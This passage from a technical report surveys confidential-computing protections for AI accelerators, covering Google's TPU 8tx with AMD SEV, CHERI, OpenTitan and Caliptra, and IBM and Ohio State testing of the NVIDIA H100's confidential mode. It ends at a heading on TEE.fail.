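Google's confidential TPU takes nearly the opposite approach, with protection that starts in the CPU. The TPU 8tx, announced on 9 November 2026, uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a training chip from April, but Google replaced its own Arm-based Axion host processor with AMD's 5th Gen EPYC.

Google calls the 8tx a new "system" rather than a new chip. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026), Google said a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, while it can rearrange the computing, networking and storage around an existing chip much faster. Google also said outside customers had begun to ask for specialised encryption. Until then, it had designed TPUs mainly with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

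AMD has published the fullest description of how the protection works. Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which underlies its confidential virtual machines, already encrypts a virtual machine's memory. In the 8tx, SEV and the TPU together extend this protection to the accelerator. The system checks the TPU's identity and security settings before allowing it direct access to protected memory. Prompts, model weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit between the host and accelerators. While the TPU is working, "hardware isolation" protects them.

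This closely resembles TDISP, the standard that lets a confidential virtual machine accept a Blackwell GPU, although AMD does not name it in its announcement. AMD also does not claim that the TPU encrypts its own memory, so the data is probably unencrypted there, as it is on the H100.

It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the TPU itself isolates the data or whether the isolation depends on components around the chip. If the TPU does it, the necessary circuits must already have been in the 8t, because the system uses existing silicon. Where the isolation happens affects how hard it would be for someone with physical access to get round the protection.

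Google already had a weaker arrangement called Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, which handles requests that are too demanding for Pixel phones to process themselves. The phones connect to servers with AMD processors, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reports are protected by SEV-SNP, and these servers pass the work to TPUs. Google describes the TPU side as a "hardened TPU platform", not as a TEE. Its protections include disabling shell access, which an administrator could use to log in and change the software. Such measures limit what Google's staff can do, but users are relying more on how Google sets up its machines and less on limits built into the chip.

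NCC Group, a security company, assessed Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Under certain conditions, this side channel could reveal who a user was. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal.

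Customers cannot yet test the 8tx this way. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still gave no release date for it. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. It also cites a ServeTheHome report that links the choice of CPU to Google's qualification schedule for 2027, which makes a release before that year unlikely.

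Tom's Hardware notes that Google has not published a full specification, a price or the names of any customers. The most serious omission is information about attestation. A hospital would need to know who signs for the TPU, which parts of the system the attestation report covers and where to find the reference values. Without these details, the hospital has to take the description "hardware-enforced" on trust.

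These details will matter more if TPUs are installed outside Google's facilities. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres. A company that places its model there would have to worry about people with physical access to the machine, and AMD's announcement doesn't specify which physical attacks the 8tx can withstand.

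### Google's reviews of AMD's firmware

Because the 8tx relies on SEV, a flaw in AMD's processor could undo the 8tx's protection however well the TPU is designed. Google has not said why it chose AMD over Axion, but its confidential virtual machines run only on AMD and Intel processors, and TechRadar argues that Google preferred a platform it had already audited.

The best-documented audit ended in May 2022 and centred on the AMD Secure Processor. Forshaw (2022), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, describes this as an isolated Arm processor inside the EPYC CPU that acts as a root of trust and controls secure startup. Its firmware also supports SEV. Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration* describes a review lasting several months by Google Cloud's security team, Project Zero and AMD's firmware and product security teams.

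Google's reviewers had much more information than most outsiders get. In *Securing the Unseen*, Cohen and Eads (2023) list access to hardware, design documents and source code. The AMD review helped find and mitigate 19 vulnerabilities, according to *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* (Tom's Hardware). Google did a similar review of Intel TDX in 2023, and Cohen and Eads count a combined total of more than 30 catalogued vulnerabilities and confirmed issues. Google published a report on each review.

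In this joint review, AMD opened its code to Google, the two companies fixed the problems they found, and other users of the processors benefited. But the review covered 3rd Gen EPYC, and the 8tx uses the 5th generation. AMD refers to years of "deep reviews" by Google without stating which generations they included.

Google researchers later reported a flaw that the review had missed, in the way AMD processors check updates to their microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside a CPU. SecurityWeek explains that the processor used an insecure hash function to verify signatures, so an administrator of the host machine could load malicious microcode. AMD warned that this could remove SEV's protection from a virtual machine, and issued a fix. Customers can check that a machine has the fix by comparing the versions in its attestation report with the minimum safe versions in Google Cloud's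 *Security bulletins*.

University researchers have found other problems. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* reports that a team at ETH Zurich broke SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees through a flaw in how the Secure Processor sets up the table that stops a hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory mappings. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes another attack that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The main advantage of running ITX without a CPU TEE is that it would be immune to flaws of this kind.

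### What university designs add

In their survey *SoK* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues from several Chinese universities and the company Ant Group compare 51 designs for protecting accelerators. They class only four as industry designs: NVIDIA's H100 and schemes from Arm, AMD and Intel for connecting accelerators to a CPU's TEE. Most of the rest are academic, though ITX is also among them.

The survey sorts the designs by where the controlling component sits. Some designs put it in the CPU's privileged software or firmware, others in the accelerator or an attached device, and a mixed group splits control between the two sides. Graviton, ITX and the H100 put it on the accelerator's side. Forty-two of the 51 designs rely on a CPU TEE, but ITX works with any CPU, whether or not it has a TEE.

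Wang and colleagues find that many designs do not encrypt the accelerator's memory and so cannot resist physical attacks. How much this matters depends on where the memory is. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that when memory is in a separate package, an attacker can tap the wires to it, flip bits in it, or remove the chips and read them in another machine. Memory inside the accelerator's package, as on the H100, is much less exposed.

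Encrypting everything that leaves the accelerator would protect data in memory outside the package, but the usual method is slow. Each time the processor writes a block of data, it encrypts the block using the key and a new version number. If it reused a number for the same address, an attacker could learn how the two blocks differ, or put the old block back unnoticed. The processor needs the same number to read the block again. A CPU cannot predict what a program will write, so it has to keep a version number for every block. There are too many to store on the chip, so the CPU keeps them in the outside memory too, where they also need protection. A single read of data can therefore require several more reads to fetch and check the numbers.

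An accelerator can avoid most of this extra traffic because, as Lee and colleagues point out, neural network accelerators generally move data in a regular, predetermined order. MGX, a 2022 Cornell University design included in the survey, therefore calculates the version numbers on the chip instead of storing them.

Suppose the diagnostic model is processing its twentieth scan. The accelerator finishes layer 5 of the network and writes the output to memory with a version number that stands for "scan 20, layer 5". When layer 6 needs that output, the accelerator can work out the version number from its own position in the program, so it doesn't have to fetch the number. If an attacker has replaced the output with the layer 5 output from scan 19, the check fails because that block was written with a different number. The weights don't change while the model is in use, so they can all share one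 version number.

Accelerators also move data in large pieces, so they need fewer tags. In ITX, each frame's number and tag together take up 32 bytes, which is a quarter of the smallest possible frame (128 bytes) but only about 3% of the largest (1 kilobyte).

ITX implemented the underlying idea in silicon. Its compiler works out the frame numbers in advance, but ITX uses them for traffic over PCIe. MGX-style memory encryption has not got that far. The MGX team tested its design in simulation, and a related design, GuardNN, ran on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

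The method works best when the computation follows the same path every time. It would probably be harder to apply to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different pieces of text through different parts of the network. Encryption also leaves memory addresses visible, so an attacker who taps the wires can record which ones the accelerator reads and writes, and may be able to infer the network's structure. If the access pattern is the same for every scan, though, it reveals little about the patient.

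Regular data movement also helps against side channels. Lee and colleagues explain that an attacker who times a neural-network accelerator usually learns only coarse facts, such as how long a whole layer takes. Power measurements are also harder to interpret because many arithmetic units run at once. But coarse information can be enough to reconstruct a model's architecture, and researchers have shown that some power attacks work remotely, through power-monitoring software.

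The review also covers hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits that someone adds during design or manufacture. They can escape normal testing if they are rarely active. ITX guards against a factory that tampers with firmware or tries to copy secrets, but its designers trust the finished chip packages and largely assume they contain no trojans.

Few of the university designs are close to deployment. Wang and colleagues found that 43 of the 51 designs support only one type of accelerator and that 12 have public source code. A company adopting one would often have to rework it for a different chip, usually without the original code.

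## CHERI and OpenTitan: two established models of joint hardware development

Universities have worked on general hardware security for longer and more deeply than on confidential GPUs. CHERI is a processor design that catches a common kind of programming error. The University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International developed it, and Arm has built it into a prototype chip. OpenTitan is a root-of-trust chip with a published design. Google launched it with lowRISC, a not-for-profit company that grew out of Cambridge, and ETH Zurich is a partner.

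Although neither project was started to protect machine learning, researchers at Cambridge have since tried CHERI on a GPU, and parts of OpenTitan are going into Caliptra, a shared root of trust for data-centre chips, including accelerators.

### How CHERI stops a program from reading the wrong memory

A TEE protects a program from outside access but doesn't fix bugs in the program itself. In the hospital example, a faulty diagnostic program could read past the end of one patient's scan and return part of the next patient's. *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that attribute around 70% of security vulnerabilities in major software projects to memory errors of this general kind.

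These errors are common in C and C++, and in languages based on them, such as CUDA for NVIDIA's GPUs. Programs in these languages find data through pointers, which are memory addresses. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number, and the hardware has no record of which data it was meant for.

CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability holds an address, its bounds (where the data starts and ends) and its permissions, such as whether the program may write there. The processor checks these each time the program uses the capability to access memory.

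A small CUDA program in CAPcelerate's *Towards a CHERI-Enabled GPU* (2021) shows the difference. It stores two numbers side by side, each four bytes long:

| Address | Name | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3fffd30 | data | da1a |
| 3fffd34 | secret | c0de |

The program creates a pointer to "data" and then tries to read the next item. An ordinary GPU adds four to the address, reads "secret" and prints c0de. With CHERI, the capability for "data" covers only the four bytes that start at 3fffd30. The program can still calculate the address 3fffd34, but the processor raises an out-of-bounds error when the program tries to read from it.

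To stop programs from forging capabilities, CHERI keeps a hidden one-bit tag beside each one. Ordinary data never has a valid tag. A program can create a capability only from one it already holds, and the new one can never have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. If the diagnostic program gave an untrusted outside image library a capability for one scan and nothing else, the library could not reach the other scans, even if an attacker had taken it over.

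Bounds do not help when a program keeps using a pointer after it has freed the memory. By then the same memory may hold another patient's scan, and the old capability still covers it. The system has to cancel every copy of that capability, but CHERI doesn't track where the copies are, so, as *PICASSO* (2026) explains, the system has to search all of the program's memory and registers. The tags make this search reliable by distinguishing capabilities from ordinary numbers, but it still takes time.

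CHERI and a TEE therefore address different fears on the hospital's list. CHERI reduces the risk that the agreed program leaks the scans by mistake, but it doesn't encrypt memory or prove to a distant hospital what a machine is running. *CHERI-TrEE* (Van Strydonck, Noorman and colleagues, 2023), from two Belgian universities and the University of Birmingham, combines the two by adding isolated areas and attestation to a CHERI processor. The design is for small embedded devices, and its threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, so it is far from able to protect a rented server.

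### From Cambridge to Arm's Morello board

Watson (2024), one of the Cambridge researchers behind CHERI, illustrates its progress in his slides with a 2013 tablet built around an FPGA and a high-performance Arm chip from 2022. Arm had been working with Cambridge since 2014, but a chip maker gains little from CHERI until programmers use it, and they need a chip to do so.

The British government tried to break this deadlock with Digital Security by Design (DSbD), a programme that started in 2019 with £70 million. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) from UKRI, the country's main public research funder, counts a further £30 million from other parts of government and £238 million from private companies, twice the target for private money.

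Nearly £132 million of the private figure is "aligned" investment, which means research spending beyond the activities that the programme funded, mostly by large companies such as Google and Microsoft. This spending is good evidence that these companies took CHERI seriously, but counting it overstates what they paid towards joint projects.

Arm contributed the Morello board. Richard Grisenthwaite of Arm told the UK Parliament that the company added CHERI to a high-end processor of the kind used in servers and made several hundred boards available. The open-source software company Linaro and the University of Edinburgh also worked on the project. Digital Catapult's *Digital Security by Design programme case study* describes a scheme that gave smaller businesses access. It gave 51 of them technical help, and £15,000 to those that qualified. Government missions took more boards to the United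 States and Australia.

People who received a board could run CheriBSD, a complete operating system adapted from the open-source FreeBSD. CheriBSD can be compiled so that every pointer in the kernel and in ordinary programs is a capability.

The programme also produced formal proofs, which are mathematical arguments that a computer checks line by line. Their main result is that a program cannot use Morello's instructions to give itself access to memory beyond what its capabilities allow. The whole scheme depends on this property. The proofs cover only the specification of the instructions, so a mistake in the circuits that carry them out could still break the protection.

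CHERI's effect on speed is less settled. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes how a capability takes up 128 bits on a 64-bit machine, where a pointer takes 64. Programs with many pointers therefore need more memory and fill the processor's caches sooner. Measurements from Morello cover one prototype, which Arm made by adding CHERI to an existing processor. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue in *TechReport* that the effect on performance in general "remains understudied" because researchers had no simulator detailed enough to compare different ways of building a CHERI chip. Their group at the University of Kaiserslautern-Landau has released such a simulator.

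### Why CHERI went to microcontrollers first

The original business plan was for Arm to put CHERI into a reference design, which phone makers and the main mobile operating systems would then adopt. UKRI now considers this unlikely in the medium term. The technology works, but updating all the software would be too expensive unless a major supplier of phones or software demanded it.

Elsewhere in the evaluation, UKRI states that CHERI needs only minimal code changes. The two findings are compatible because, although an individual program may need few changes, someone has to recompile and test all the code that runs on a phone, and there is an enormous amount of it from many companies.

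Microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and industrial equipment, run far less software, and one company often controls all of it. DSbD funded two microcontroller test boards from lowRISC, Sonata and Symphony. They use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use in a processor without paying Arm. The last group of businesses in the access scheme received these boards instead of Morello. Microsoft had already announced its own small CHERI processor in September 2022, and it published the design in February 2023. Codasip, a European company that licenses processor designs, demonstrated what UKRI calls the first commercial implementation of CHERI in 2023.

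Even so, when UKRI's evaluators reported in July 2025, no product based on the programme's work was on sale. The evaluators expected the first ones at the end of that year or early in 2026, from companies including SCI Semiconductor and Secqai. In September 2026, lowRISC was still presenting its CHERI work as projects, named Sunburst and COSMIC. It argues that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which restricts the sale of connected products with known exploitable flaws, will create demand for such hardware. That is plausible, though lowRISC has an interest in saying so.

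How much CHERI would reduce attacks is also uncertain. UKRI's evaluators write that about 70% of reported vulnerabilities are memory-safety problems, and that the technology can mitigate 70% of known memory-safety vulnerabilities. If both figures are right, CHERI would mitigate about half of all reported vulnerabilities.

DSbD did better at getting universities and companies to work together. Joint teams from industry and academia delivered 61% of its projects, which produced 209 publications. It was weaker at connecting small companies with large ones. Only one in twenty of the projects meant to build up CHERI's software and prepare small firms brought the two together.

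### CHERI on a GPU

DSbD also funded CAPcelerate, a £1.2 million project at Cambridge that studied whether CHERI could work in GPUs, AI accelerators and FPGAs. It is the only part of this work that directly concerns accelerators.

GPU programs have the same memory errors as CPU programs. Naylor and colleagues cite a study by Erb and colleagues that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU applications. A buffer overflow occurs when a program runs past the end of its allotted memory. Naylor and colleagues concede that GPU code is generally less critical to security than CPU code, but the difference is shrinking. One of NVIDIA's compilers lets GPU code reach the memory of the CPU program that started it, so an error on the GPU can now expose that memory too.

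CHERI is difficult to add to a GPU because it doubles the width of every register. A GPU runs a huge number of threads (separate strands of a program) at once, each with its own registers. NVIDIA's GA100, the chip in the A100, supports more than 250,000 threads. On the Cambridge prototype, simply widening every register increased register storage by 103%. Earlier researchers had dismissed CHERI on GPUs because of this overhead.

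Naylor and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the extra register storage. A GPU runs its threads in groups, usually of 32 on NVIDIA's chips, and the threads in a group carry out the same instruction at the same time. Suppose 32 threads each process one pixel of the same scan. They need 32 different addresses, but their capabilities all have the scan's bounds and permissions, so the hardware can store those once for the group. This cut the extra register storage from 103% to 14%. They forecast that it would fall to 7% if the compiler limited how many registers could hold capabilities.

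They also noticed that GPU programs seldom use some of CHERI's new instructions in their most frequently run code. Moving these instructions into a unit that the threads share reduced the added logic by 44%. The remaining added logic was slightly more than one extra multiplier for each thread in a group would require.

With CHERI, test programs ran 1.6% slower on average, with no changes to their source code. The Cambridge team also rewrote the programs in Rust, a language that checks bounds in software, and these checks added 34% to the running time. The Rust figure comes from an experimental version of the language for this one GPU, so better compilers might narrow the gap, but CHERI's overhead is much lower.

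The results would be more convincing on a larger chip. The prototype uses 32-bit addresses and has a single streaming multiprocessor, a block that GPU makers repeat many times (the GA100 supports 128). It also lacks a commercial GPU's elaborate shared memory system. Naylor and colleagues estimate that CHERI would increase a full GPU's total on-chip storage by less than 3.5%, but this assumes that register storage grows by the forecast 7% and that registers make up less than half of the total.

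*CHERI-SIMT report* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2025) has six authors, all at Cambridge, and credits only public funding. A GPU maker would have to repeat the experiment on its own design before anyone could say how much overhead CHERI would add to a product.

A maker that doesn't want to alter its cores could instead use CapChecker, a component proposed in *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026). It sits between an accelerator and main memory and checks the accelerator's requests against capabilities. Servers already have a component that restricts what a device can reach, but it works on whole pages of memory, typically 4 kilobytes each. An accelerator with permission to read one short patient record could therefore read whatever else was on the page. CapChecker would limit it to the record and work with accelerators of different designs. But it needs a CHERI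 processor to supply the capabilities, and no mainstream server has one.

### OpenTitan, a root of trust that anyone can inspect

CHERI changes how a whole processor handles memory, while OpenTitan is a small separate chip that serves as a machine's root of trust. Unlike NVIDIA, OpenTitan's partners publish their design so that customers and researchers can check it themselves.

Google started OpenTitan with lowRISC in 2018 and announced it in November 2019. lowRISC's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* describes the company as a neutral home for shared engineering. lowRISC hosts the project, employs its own engineers, and doesn't compete with the partners by selling chips. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) lists the other partners: the chip makers Nuvoton, Winbond and Rivos, the storage companies Seagate and Western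 Digital, the security companies G+D Mobile Security and zeroRISC, and ETH Zurich. OpenTitan's processor core, Ibex, began as an ETH Zurich design, and Microsoft's small CHERI processor is a version of the same core.

OpenTitan contributors propose design changes publicly on GitHub, where others review them. Larger changes start as a written request for comments, which a technical committee approves or rejects. The project reports that its community handles hundreds of proposed changes and problem reports a month. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that more than 275 people have contributed code and that more than 40,000 tests run every night. The tests exercise over 90% of the design, by the usual measures. They are good at catching changes that break something by accident, but a design can pass every test and still have a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

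The way chips are made limits this openness. The partners mainly publish register-transfer-level code, which describes the chip's logic. To manufacture the chip, a company also needs detailed layouts, memory blocks, fuses and analogue circuits suited to a particular factory. Foundries and other suppliers normally provide these under confidentiality agreements, so the partners cannot publish them. A customer can therefore read the logic but cannot confirm from the published files alone that the chip in a laptop matches it.

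Laboratory tests on finished chips help to fill this gap. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how the German research institute tested engineering samples and production chips with the design teams from Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton before Google put any in its servers. As the project's security testing partner, Fraunhofer will examine designs before and after tape-out. Changes suggested before tape-out can still go into the chip, whereas university researchers who buy a finished GPU can only report its flaws.

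OpenTitan took more than seven years to reach a product. The partners froze the logic in June 2023 and taped out that November. In February 2024 they had working samples and announced the chip as the first open-source chip to be commercially available. Nuvoton began production a year later, and Google announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale. It expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year.

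Buyers can get the chip from a commercial supplier or have the design manufactured themselves. They can also take control of a chip's firmware updates, so they no longer need the maker to approve each one. For a cloud company, this reduces the number of suppliers it has to trust.

### Caliptra, a root of trust inside the accelerator

A separate chip such as OpenTitan is vulnerable through its wiring to the processor it protects. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) notes that an attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the slow connection that carries the firmware. Graphcore's ITX prototype had a similar problem, and its designers wanted to move the root of trust onto the accelerator.

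Caliptra is a ready-made block for doing this. Its founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, announced it in 2022 for data-centre chips such as CPUs, GPUs and storage controllers. Before then, a server might contain a processor with one kind of root of trust, a network card with another and an accelerator with none. *Caliptra* (2023), a presentation at the chip-design conference Hot Chips, calls this variety a "massive drain" on operations. The variety also affects the hospital, because customers see the measurements from each device and need a consistent way to interpret them.

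Caliptra gives a chip its identity and signs its attestation reports, using firmware measurements that the chip's other startup hardware sends it. Anyone may build Caliptra into a chip free of charge. Much as with OpenTitan, the published design covers the logic, and the company that uses it supplies the memory, fuses and source of random noise.

Caliptra is also small. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) gives a total of 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography. A data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors, so Caliptra's size is no reason to leave it out.

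CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), from the open-hardware association that hosts the project, explains that anyone can attend meetings and contribute after signing a licence agreement. But a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can overrule the fourth if each has one vote. The committee also controls the project's rules and trademark, and it has no university members.

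Academic work reaches Caliptra indirectly, mostly through lowRISC and the components Caliptra takes from OpenTitan. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) credits lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and the wider community with improving the testing tools for Caliptra 2.2, including tests for the processor core and the encryption hardware.

It is harder to say which accelerators contain Caliptra. Google Cloud says it protects the firmware on "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but doesn't name a TPU generation, and its account of the 8tx gives no details of the root of trust. The H100 cannot include Caliptra, because it went on sale before the first version was finished. NVIDIA's membership does not prove that its later GPUs include it. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted, after conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would require it in every computing, networking and storage-controller chip they buy for their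 data centres. Though not an announced policy, such a requirement would give accelerator makers a strong incentive to include Caliptra.

### What accelerator makers can take from each

| | CHERI | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Public money, with a large amount of related spending by companies | Coalition members | Member companies |
| Ownership of results | Cambridge publishes the specification; companies own the processors they build from it | Published design under an open-source licence | Published design under an open-source licence |
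| Time to silicon | 2013 research prototype, 2022 Morello chip | 2018 start, 2024 samples, 2026 laptops | 2022 announcement, first release in 2024 |
| Universities | Invented the design and still lead research on it | ETH Zurich is a partner; lowRISC came from Cambridge | No formal role in decisions |

OpenTitan reached ordinary buyers sooner than CHERI mainly because other companies had to change less to adopt it. A laptop maker can add a root of trust without rewriting the laptop's applications. CHERI changes the instructions that all software relies on, so compilers, operating systems and programs have to change too. More money would have helped CHERI, but DSbD's experience with phones suggests that the larger obstacle was getting so many companies to coordinate their changes.

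This obstacle may be lower for GPUs. NVIDIA designs its chips and also writes the driver, the CUDA compiler and many of the standard libraries, so it could make most of the necessary changes itself. Arm had no such control over phone software. The Cambridge test programs needed only recompiling, which also suggests a lower obstacle, although they were small benchmarks and real AI software is far larger. But NVIDIA has no evident commercial reason to adopt CHERI, since no large customer has publicly asked for it in a GPU as Microsoft asked for confidential computing.

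A shared root of trust is the easier of the two to adopt now. It suits the smaller accelerator companies that Brundage and colleagues worried about in 2020, because they can start from a tested design instead of paying to develop their own. They still have to fit it into each new chip and protect everything around it. A root of trust can attest to an accelerator's firmware, but it doesn't isolate the accelerator's memory or encrypt its links.

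lowRISC, the organisation behind OpenTitan, may be as useful a precedent as the chip. It let competing companies work on one design for years, with engineers who stayed on the project when a partner's priorities changed. University departments rarely have the staff to maintain a commercial chip design for that long, and chip makers have little reason to maintain one for their rivals. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* cites OpenTitan in support of a £50 million British testbed for AI hardware. The proposed open-source guarantee processors, which would prove how someone uses an accelerator, would need the same kind of public design and outside testing.

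## Outside testing of confidential GPUs

NVIDIA keeps most details of its confidential mode private, whereas OpenTitan's partners publish their design so that anyone can check it. Outsiders therefore have to work out how NVIDIA's mode works before they can test it. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University did this for the H100 and found small leaks of information related to the data, but did not read the data itself. A team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix attacked the CPU that a confidential GPU depends on. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the team ran work on an unprotected machine that still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

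### Why the H100 was hard to test

The first study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), appeared in July 2025 and described how the H100's confidential mode works and where it falls short. The team presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at the MLSys conference in 2026. None of the eight authors works for NVIDIA; six work at IBM Research and two at Ohio State. The US National Science Foundation funded part of the work at Ohio State.

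Customers can switch on confidential mode without changing their applications, but it is much harder for researchers to find out whether it works. NVIDIA's overviews show the GPU's security processors as boxes in a diagram and explain little about what each one does. Its patents give more detail but are written to cover as many designs as possible, so it is difficult to tell which one NVIDIA built.

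Some of the software is open source, including the attestation tools and the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. The GPU's firmware is closed, and so is most of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Confidential mode also has to work with older components that NVIDIA did not design for it. As a result, data can travel between the CPU and the GPU by six routes, each with its own format and protection.

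### Reconstructing the system from its traffic

The team used a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s. Confidential mode did not yet support several GPUs at once on this machine, so each test ran on a single GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine.

The researchers added recording code to the open-source drivers to log the commands the drivers sent to the GPU and their order. They could not do this with the closed parts of CUDA, but CUDA relies on OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, so they substituted a modified copy that logged each call to encrypt or decrypt data. They then compared the logs with NVIDIA's patents to work out which part of the GPU performed which task.

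This method reveals much more about what enters and leaves the GPU than about what happens inside. For instance, NVIDIA's speakers said in a 2023 talk that one security processor switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but the patents describe another processor, SEC2, doing this. The team could not determine which is correct and argues that the answer doesn't affect security, because customers have to trust both processors anyway. That is fair under the threat model, but anyone looking for flaws in the firmware would want to know which processor to examine.

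### What the tests showed about start-up

The H100 starts up as a chain in which each component checks the next:

1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its own permanent boot code checks its firmware, and on some machines a separate controller made by Microchip checks it too.
2. This processor verifies the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. That firmware then verifies the rest.
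3. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, which sets up the protected memory, checks commands and erases data after use.
4. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it.

The team took the order of the chain from an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum, a sign of how thin the official documentation is. The team could not observe how SEC2 starts, because that happens entirely inside the GPU.

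Of the 44 keys, 32 belong to the copy engines, the units that move large amounts of data in and out of the GPU. Each of the eight engines has separate keys for incoming and outgoing data, and for the operating system and ordinary programs. An attacker who obtained one key could therefore decrypt only part of the traffic.

The researchers also tested the BAR0 decoupler, the circuit that limits the host's view of the GPU's control registers. They wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the whole 16-megabyte register space in more than four million four-byte reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations returned something that was neither zero nor an error.

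This is strong evidence that the decoupler hides nearly all the registers, as NVIDIA's engineers had described. The remaining 1,042 may be harmless management controls, but NVIDIA has not published what they do, and the team has called on the company to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones a hostile host could change.

Attestation worked as designed in the tests, but it leaves the customer heavily reliant on NVIDIA. The GPU's report contains 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. To check it, the customer's software:

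- verifies a chain of five certificates, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver;
- asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them;
- downloads the reference values from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report.

If the check passes, the hospital knows that it has a genuine H100 running firmware that NVIDIA approves. It still doesn't know whether that firmware has flaws, and outsiders cannot read the firmware to find out.

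### Leaks between the CPU and the GPU

Most of the findings concern the bounce buffer, the shared memory through which the driver and the GPU exchange encrypted data. The host can read and alter anything in it, so every item there needs its own protection. The table shows what the team found on each of the six routes.

| Route | What it carries | What a hostile host could learn or do |
|---|---|---|
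| Management requests | The driver's instructions to the GPU System Processor, and the replies | Read the labels on encrypted messages; possibly reorder, repeat or drop requests |
| Small memory transfers | Data that the driver reads from or writes to protected memory | Estimate the size of a transfer from how long it takes |
| Fault reports | Records of programs that tried to use memory wrongly | See when a new report arrives |
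| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Read and alter the queue used during set-up, but not the signed commands themselves |
| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe memory that a program has finished with | Read the commands and alter the signal that reports completion |
| CUDA | The customer's data, model weights and programs | Unknown |

On the first route, the driver encrypts the content of each request but leaves the surrounding information readable, including the next message's position in the queue and how many parts the message has. When a message has more than one part, an observer can infer the type of request with high accuracy. In the hospital example, an administrator at the cloud company could follow some of the GPU's activity but could not see a scan. The administrator might also change the queue positions, making the GPU process a request twice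 or miss it.

The timing leak is less precise. The researchers recorded all 4,394 small transfers during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed time of making a request hid any difference in size. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An attacker could probably distinguish a large transfer from a small one, but the researchers did not use the difference to recover anything about a customer's work.

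Memory erasure has a hardware weakness. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it cannot send the driver an encrypted signal that it has finished erasing. The driver signs its commands to SEC2, which stops anyone from altering them, though the host can read them. NVIDIA has since reserved an encryption key for this route, which the driver doesn't use yet. The team suspects a later version will use it to hide the commands, but this would not protect the signals SEC2 sends back.

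The severity of these weaknesses is partly a matter of judgement. In the 2025 version, Gu and colleagues classed a host's tampering with the set-up queue for unified memory as denial of service, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes. In the 2026 version, they classed the same weakness as a partial loss of integrity. According to both versions, SEC2 would still refuse any command with an invalid signature, so the attacker could disrupt the order of work but could not introduce new commands.

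The team could not assess the most important route, CUDA, which carries scans, model weights and programs. The researchers saw CUDA fetch the right kinds of keys and call the encryption functions, but they could not follow the data through the closed software. They describe how NVIDIA ought to protect the data, but label this as speculation. They conclude in their slides that confidential mode secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it". Their evidence that it secures a customer's own data is indirect.

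The team recommends encrypting the message labels and either making all requests take the same time or adding random delays. Blackwell's TEE-I/O could go further by avoiding the bounce buffer. But according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still listed only the bounce-buffer method for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe link in February 2026, and its developers plan to add the rest in later releases.

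The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publishing. Neither version of their paper mentions a reply, a fix or a disagreement about severity. NVIDIA may have responded privately or changed its drivers after the tested versions, 550 and 570, but customers have no public account of this. Google's review of AMD's firmware, by contrast, ended in a public report.

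### TEE.fail and the attacks before it

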